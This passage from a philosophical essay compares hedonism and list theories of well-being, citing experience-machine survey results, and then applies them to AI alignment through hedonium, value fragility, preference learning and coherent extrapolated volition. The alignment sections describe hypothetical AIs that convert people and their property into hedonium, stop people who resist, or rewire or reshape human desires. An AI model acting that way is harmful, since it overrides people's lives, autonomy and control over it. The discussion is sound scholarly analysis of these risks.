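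Parfit also discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great and useful discoveries in applied mathematics but still prefers to count. Anyone who thinks the best life is the one a person would prefer, knowing the alternatives, has to say that counting could be best for him. Rawls accepted this. The man lacks much of what is on Parfit's list, and perfectionists will say he wastes his abilities. It is less clear how he fares on Fletcher's list, since he succeeds in what he sets out to do. To deny that this is an achievement, Fletcher would need to say that only some aims are worth achieving.

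The case is less damaging to hedonists. Parfit himself finds it more plausible to defer to people's preferences about their own experiences, however odd, than to their preferences about the rest of their lives. The example also mixes the man's own good with the good of others, because useful mathematics would help other people. If the mathematics had no use and he would enjoy it less, it is much less obvious that he is mistaken about his own good.

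### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give people any experience they liked. They would seem to write a great novel or make a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes on their brains. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in because they want to do things, to be a certain sort of person and to be in contact with reality. If those are good for people in themselves, hedonism is false.

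Felipe De Brigard suspected in 2010 that people refuse to plug into the experience machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. He therefore reversed the choice. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates whether they would unplug if they learned that their whole life so far had been a computer program. He told some of them nothing about their real life, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

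In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the case. In the version designed to be fairest, students advised a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed those years far more than his years outside it. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and presented it to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

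| Experimenter | Choice | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original machine | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | leave the machine for an unknown real life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | leave it for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | leave it for Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |

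De Brigard's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people care about reality above all. Half of his students would have stayed in the machine even if they would be rich outside it. But his groups were small, and as Rowland points out, status quo bias favours staying in the machine in these scenarios. Leaving would also mean losing everyone the students knew. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, cites the 13 per cent as the effect of reversing Nozick's choice. That figure comes from the prison version, and people can dislike prison without being biased towards the status quo. De Brigard still explains his results by status quo bias, and in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025) he adds that aversion to risk may play a part.

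Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, separates the influences better by breaking down the 40-point difference between his two results. Removing distractions from Nozick's story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and Boris's divided past for the last 12. Status quo bias is therefore real, but it explains only part of why people refuse the machine. Weijers concluded that his fairest version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

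Rowland noticed that someone could value reality and still send Boris to the machine because he would be so much happier there. When both lives were equally happy, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Buscicchi objects that Rowland gave participants no option to say that the two lives were equally good. Rowland's best answer is that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between reality and the machine, and that most participants explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself.

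Buscicchi has a stronger objection. Nobody can be certain that hedonism is true, so it makes sense for people to choose reality when they lose nothing by doing so. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

Weijers's 2018 surveys, also on Mechanical Turk, suggest that much of that weight comes from people's attachment to others. Of 140 participants, 42 per cent said they should accept a place in a machine offering a more enjoyable life. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent said they would accept. In the machine, they would meet only simulations of the people they loved, but they could not get those people back by staying out.

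None of this directly compares poetry with push-pin. In the machine, Clara would lose real friends and achievements, but perhaps not her awareness of beauty, since she could read Keats there and understand the poems as well as she would in a library. Someone could therefore refuse the machine because of friendship and still agree with Bentham about poetry.

### Hedonist replies

Crisp admits that most people recoil from the idea that a life of real achievement is no better than a machine's perfect copy of it. He thinks hedonists can explain why. People usually enjoy writing novels, making discoveries and acting bravely, and those who pursue such things for their own sake tend to be happier than those who pursue pleasure directly. People who have learned to value achievement will go on valuing it in imaginary cases where it adds no pleasure. Crisp also suggests that hunter-gatherers rewarded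 successful members with food and esteem, which taught people to value achievement.

This may well be how people came to value achievement, but they could have come to value it the same way if it really is good. Evolution also explains why people value pleasure. Crisp replies that all human beings have sought pleasure, whereas how much people value achievement varies between cultures. But people everywhere have also sought friends, so the argument is of little use to a hedonist who denies that friendship is good in itself.

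Buscicchi reports a different explanation from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. The person who really makes discoveries helps the world and the person in the machine does not, so people may be judging the first life morally better and mistaking this for a judgment about well-being. This is plausible when the discoveries are useful, but less so for Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who wrongly believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Even if he does as much for the world as a man who really is loved and respected, his life seems to go worse for him, although he need not be a morally worse person.

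Hedonists can also ask why these particular things belong on a list. Fletcher answers that hedonism is itself a list with one item, and that hedonists cannot say why pleasure is good without repeating themselves, because explanations have to stop somewhere. He would test each entry by imagining two people whose lives differ only in that respect and asking whether one is better off. This is a fair reply to the charge that lists are uniquely arbitrary, but he leaves six goods unexplained and the hedonist leaves only one. He also does not say how much each good is worth, so his list cannot settle close cases.

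The hardest question for list theorists is how something can be good for a person who feels nothing for it. Crisp imagines a woman who writes a great novel, makes discoveries and acts well, but enjoys none of it. He doubts that her life has any value for her. Fletcher answers that every good on his list involves some positive attitude. For example, friendship involves caring about each other, and achievement involves wanting to succeed. He adds that hedonists face a version of the same problem, since they must say that pleasure is good for an ascetic who wants none of it.

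That reply defends Fletcher's list better than Parfit's, because a person can know a great deal, or recognise that a poem is beautiful, without caring. The hybrid theory deals with this by requiring enthusiasm as well. But Crisp's case is less decisive than it looks. Freud had little pleasure while he was in torment, but his clear thoughts may still have been good for him because he wanted them so much.

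Critics also call list theories elitist, much as Bentham complained that judges of taste spoiled other people's fun. Fletcher replies that saying what is good for people doesn't give anyone permission to force it on them. This answers the worry about coercion, but Ada may still resent being told that her life is worse than her sister's. Whether a list theory implies this depends on what is on the list. She has grounds for complaint if fine art is the only good besides pleasure. But if the list also includes friendship and virtue, a kind woman who regularly plays push-pin with a friend may be better off than a lonely connoisseur of poetry.

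## What an AI that adds up value should count as good

A powerful AI that misjudged Ada's evenings of push-pin while arranging everyone's future could do far more harm than a list theorist who made the same mistake. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, explains why engineers might end up with a machine that adds up value. In reinforcement learning, they train a program by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. A utilitarian also tries to bring about the largest total of something good, so Gabriel expects utilitarian theories to be easier to build into such a program than theories about rights. Someone still has to decide what the reward measures, which could be pleasure, a list of goods, whatever people choose, or whatever they would choose after reflection.

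### Pleasure and nothing else

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagined an all-powerful genie that enforces one moral theory throughout the universe, exactly as worded. If the theory says to maximise pleasure, they expected the genie to fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. They thought a machine far better than people at achieving its goals might do the same. Such hypothetical matter, arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources, is usually called hedonium.

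Suppose a year of one person's life yields 1,000 units of pleasure, and hedonium would yield a million units from the same matter and energy.

1. The machine counts only the total, so it makes no difference who or what feels the pleasure.
2. Leaving the person alone for a year therefore costs 999,000 units.
3. The same reasoning applies to the person's house and food, and finally to the matter in her body.
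4. She would resist, which gives the machine a reason to stop her first. If it is powerful enough, it can.

Muehlhauser and Helm put part of the blame on literal-mindedness, but a machine with perfect common sense and no ill will would reach the same result if it aimed only at total pleasure. In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the utilitarian with "Clippy", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, and he names Bentham alongside Clippy. Bentham wrote nothing about such machines, and he resented critics who spoiled harmless amusements. But if only the total counts, Potemkin's solitaire and poetry are both safe only until something else gives more pleasure for the same resources. Carlsmith jokes that a utilitarian would notice that a man watching trashy television could enjoy Mozart more, and would then regret that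 neither pastime is hedonium.

The result also depends on what the programmers mean by pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm cite neuroscientists who think of pleasure as a "gloss" that certain parts of the brain add to a sensation. A machine that maximised this gloss in humans might keep people alive and alter their brains so that lying still on the ground felt wonderful. If the programmers instead counted any reward signal, the machine might build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest possible number, which few hedonists would recognise as pleasure.

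Hedonists have a good reply to the part about killing people, which is that hedonism about well-being does not imply that anyone may kill one person to make room for a happier one. Carlsmith himself distinguishes an AI that takes people's lives and property from one that respects both but uses distant galaxies in ways those people dislike. If a machine made hedonium only from matter nobody was using, critics would have to object that endless bliss is not good enough.

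Some people accept even that future as ideal. They think people who recoil from it are confusing pleasure with its usual sources, such as variety. Suppose that ten minutes of Haydn and five minutes each of Haydn and Mozart are equally pleasant. They say anyone who still prefers the mixture is probably imagining a little extra enjoyment from the change, and so counting that enjoyment twice. That may explain some of the preference, but they assume that people can't reasonably want variety for its own sake, which their opponents deny.

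### Many goods, and how easily a future could lose them

Muehlhauser and Helm wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), rejected the first answer in a blog post, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would one day give people the joy of scientific discovery and that real discovery would not be able to compete with them. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them.

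Yudkowsky accepts that discovery makes people happy, but argues that an act can have a welcome effect without being done only for that effect. He may take ibuprofen while writing and be glad that his headache goes, but he has other reasons for wanting it gone. He also doubts that art has value if nobody ever sees it, such as beautiful pictures made by a screensaver in a locked room. He concludes that a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. This resembles the hybrid theory that Parfit described, though Yudkowsky does not make the comparison or mention Bentham or Mill.

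In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky went further, arguing that leaving out a single value could make the whole future worthless. He imagined a mind that had nearly every human value but lacked boredom, so it would replay one excellent experience for ever. Another mind would want the feeling of discovery but not real discoveries, so it would become its own experience machine. A third would make real discoveries, but nobody would be conscious to enjoy them.

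These examples are persuasive, but they may not be typical. In another essay in his series, Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's observation that they are very specific ways of being slightly wrong. Leaving out consciousness is a large omission, and a program that learned human values from examples might make smaller, more scattered mistakes. The best general argument for fragility is that two measures can agree in ordinary cases but diverge at the extremes. Pleasure and friendship usually go together in human life, but the arrangement of matter with the most pleasure might contain no friends. Carlsmith does not think this shows that every small error is fatal.

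Carlsmith also points out that the argument, if it worked, would count against some people's values too. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss, so by Yudkowsky's standard their values would ruin the future. Even two hedonists might disagree slightly about what the best pleasure is, and each would then regard the other's hedonium as little better than paperclips. Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger comes from letting any one agent maximise without limit. People have never had identical values, and they have lived together partly because nobody had the power to impose a single set on everyone.

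In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much would be lost if a rich and peaceful civilisation got well-being wrong. Today, hedonists and list theorists mostly agree about how to help people, since money, health and education are useful on either view. But they would give very different advice to an advanced civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. If it filled the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy or growth, a list theorist could think that almost everything had been lost. If only conscious pleasure matters, filling the future with friendship, art and striving would waste resources that could have supported happiness machines.

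They illustrate the danger with an example in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, about 7 per cent of the 0.48 they treat as the best realistic outcome.

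This conclusion depends mostly on multiplying the factors. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.01 on the fifth has a product of less than 0.01, but an average of 0.72. Multiplying makes sense if the goods depend on one another, as knowledge and enjoyment do in Parfit's hybrid theory, but less sense if friendship keeps its worth in a world without much art. Someone who adds up the goods on a list therefore has less reason to fear that leaving one out would destroy most of the future's value.

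### Variety

Yudkowsky's example of boredom has since become a problem in population ethics. In *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill compares two worlds with the same number of people. In Variety, everyone leads a very good life, and no two lives are much alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Most people would prefer Variety, but almost all theories of population ethics include two principles that imply Homogeneity is better.

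If everyone in Variety were raised to the well-being of the best-off person, while their lives stayed different, the new world would be better, because some people would gain and nobody would lose. It would also have exactly as many people at each level of well-being as Homogeneity. If only those numbers matter, the new world and Homogeneity are equally good, so Homogeneity is better than Variety. The argument also applies to a list theorist who measures each life by friendship and knowledge, so it doesn't depend on hedonism.

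MacAskill avoids the conclusion by giving less value to near-duplicates. Suppose, using the formula that earlier put a ceiling on push-pin, that *n* hours of one kind of experience add 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) to the value of the world. Twenty hours of one kind add 8.8, while ten hours each of two very different kinds add 13. MacAskill's own curve stays almost straight until the number of near-duplicates becomes very large, so it would make little difference to choices on the scale of a town. On the scale of galaxies, it would soon make hedonium a poor use of resources.

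A reader commenting on a summary of MacAskill's view objects that, if enough people had already enjoyed one kind of bliss, one person's first taste of a new sweet could outweigh that same bliss for any number of other people. The ceiling does seem to allow this. If it also applies to suffering, a trillion tortured lives might be scarcely worse than a billion, and MacAskill concedes that what his view implies about very bad worlds is "hard to stomach".

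The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, answers MacAskill in *Optimization and its Discontents* by drawing on Mill's *On Liberty* rather than his ranking of pleasures. The paper uses Mill's idea of "experiments in living" to argue that nobody can know in advance which ways of life are worth having, so a society finds out by letting people try them. This is a good reason not to let a theorist or a machine settle the matter early. But it makes variety valuable as a means of discovery, so it doesn't explain why Homogeneity would still seem worse after everyone had finished experimenting.

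### Learning from what people choose

If people find out what is good by trying things, an AI might learn from what they choose. Recommender systems already work roughly like this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how many designers try to predict which item a user is most likely to engage with, and assume that the user finds that item most rewarding. Engineers who train AI systems on human ratings make a similar assumption. They look for a reward function that would explain people's judgments, then train the system to score highly on it.

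In a common model of choice, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is how much she values the option and *β* is how reliably she picks what she values. Suppose a woman picks push-pin over a poem three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so *β* times the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If *β* is 1, a program using this model calculates that she values push-pin more by 1.1 units. Like Bentham, the program gives poetry no advantage for being poetry, but it counts only her choices, not the pleasure he wanted to count.

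Her choices can't show whether she is choosing well. If *β* were −1 and she valued the poem more by 1.1 units, she would tend to pick what she values less, and the model would predict exactly the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simpler models isn't enough to rule out such absurd explanations. Nobody always chooses what they value less, but Mill's weak-willed people sometimes do. A log of clicks may look the same whether she loves the game or can't stop playing it.

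Gabriel's more general objection is that people can be mistaken about what is good, so a machine cannot learn what it ought to do just by studying what they choose. Programmers would also have to decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel or unreasonable. Mill faced a similar question when he decided who could judge between two pleasures, though Gabriel does not make the comparison.

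A machine can also satisfy people's desires by changing them. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that one built to satisfy as many human desires as possible might rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. That would be easier than building a world to suit the desires people have now, which often conflict. An app could do something similar without rewiring anyone. If it offers a man only quick games, he may lose his patience for poems, and his later choices will seem to justify what it offered. The app's records would not show that he had lost the capacity Mill compared to a tender plant.

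There is still a good case for giving people's choices some weight in themselves. Carlsmith thinks being nice to others partly means caring about what they want, even when we would want something else for them. A society can leave a stamp collector alone without proving that stamps are worth collecting. But Carlsmith rejects the view that satisfying preferences is all that matters, partly because some people want to hurt others.

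### What people would want on reflection

Muehlhauser and Helm therefore recommended starting from what people would want under better conditions. In Yudkowsky's version, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would do what idealized versions of people now alive would want it to do, so far as those versions agreed. On reflection, a man hooked on quick games might want to be able to enjoy poems again, but he might also want to go on playing.

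This resembles Mill's test, since both discount choices made in ignorance. But Mill relies on real judges, while Yudkowsky's AI must predict what people would say after reflection that they have never carried out. Mill also admits only qualified judges and accepts a majority verdict, while Yudkowsky includes all of humanity and counts only what the idealized people agree on. Carlsmith asks why only humans should be included if AIs with interests of their own already share the world.

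Carlsmith's main doubt is whether reflection would lead nearly everyone to similar values, an assumption he calls convenient and so far undefended. Yudkowsky himself has written that reality does not correct goals the way it corrects false beliefs. If, after reflection, half of humanity wanted hedonium and the other half wanted a world of varied lives, the AI would have little agreement to act on.

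Hedonium makes Mill's test especially hard to apply. A tiny mind that feels only one kind of bliss knows nothing of poetry, so it can't be a competent judge. A human might someday feel the same bliss for an hour and then compare it with reading Keats, but she would be judging as a person with memories, plans and other pleasures, which hedonium lacks.

Gabriel thinks people can design an AI without first agreeing on what is good. He sees the main task as finding fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could each endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose that different AI systems should follow standards suited to their jobs, negotiated by the people the systems affect. A general assistant would be expected to do what a good assistant does, which is not always to provide what the user clicks on. For example, a good librarian may suggest Keats to someone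 who has borrowed only thrillers, while still lending them thrillers.

This works well when people can reject a suggestion or renegotiate the rules. It helps less with choices nobody can reverse, such as what to do with galaxies that no one owns. Carlsmith thinks that even if everyone's life and property were secure, turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. Anyone who agrees needs some view of what would be a better use of those resources.
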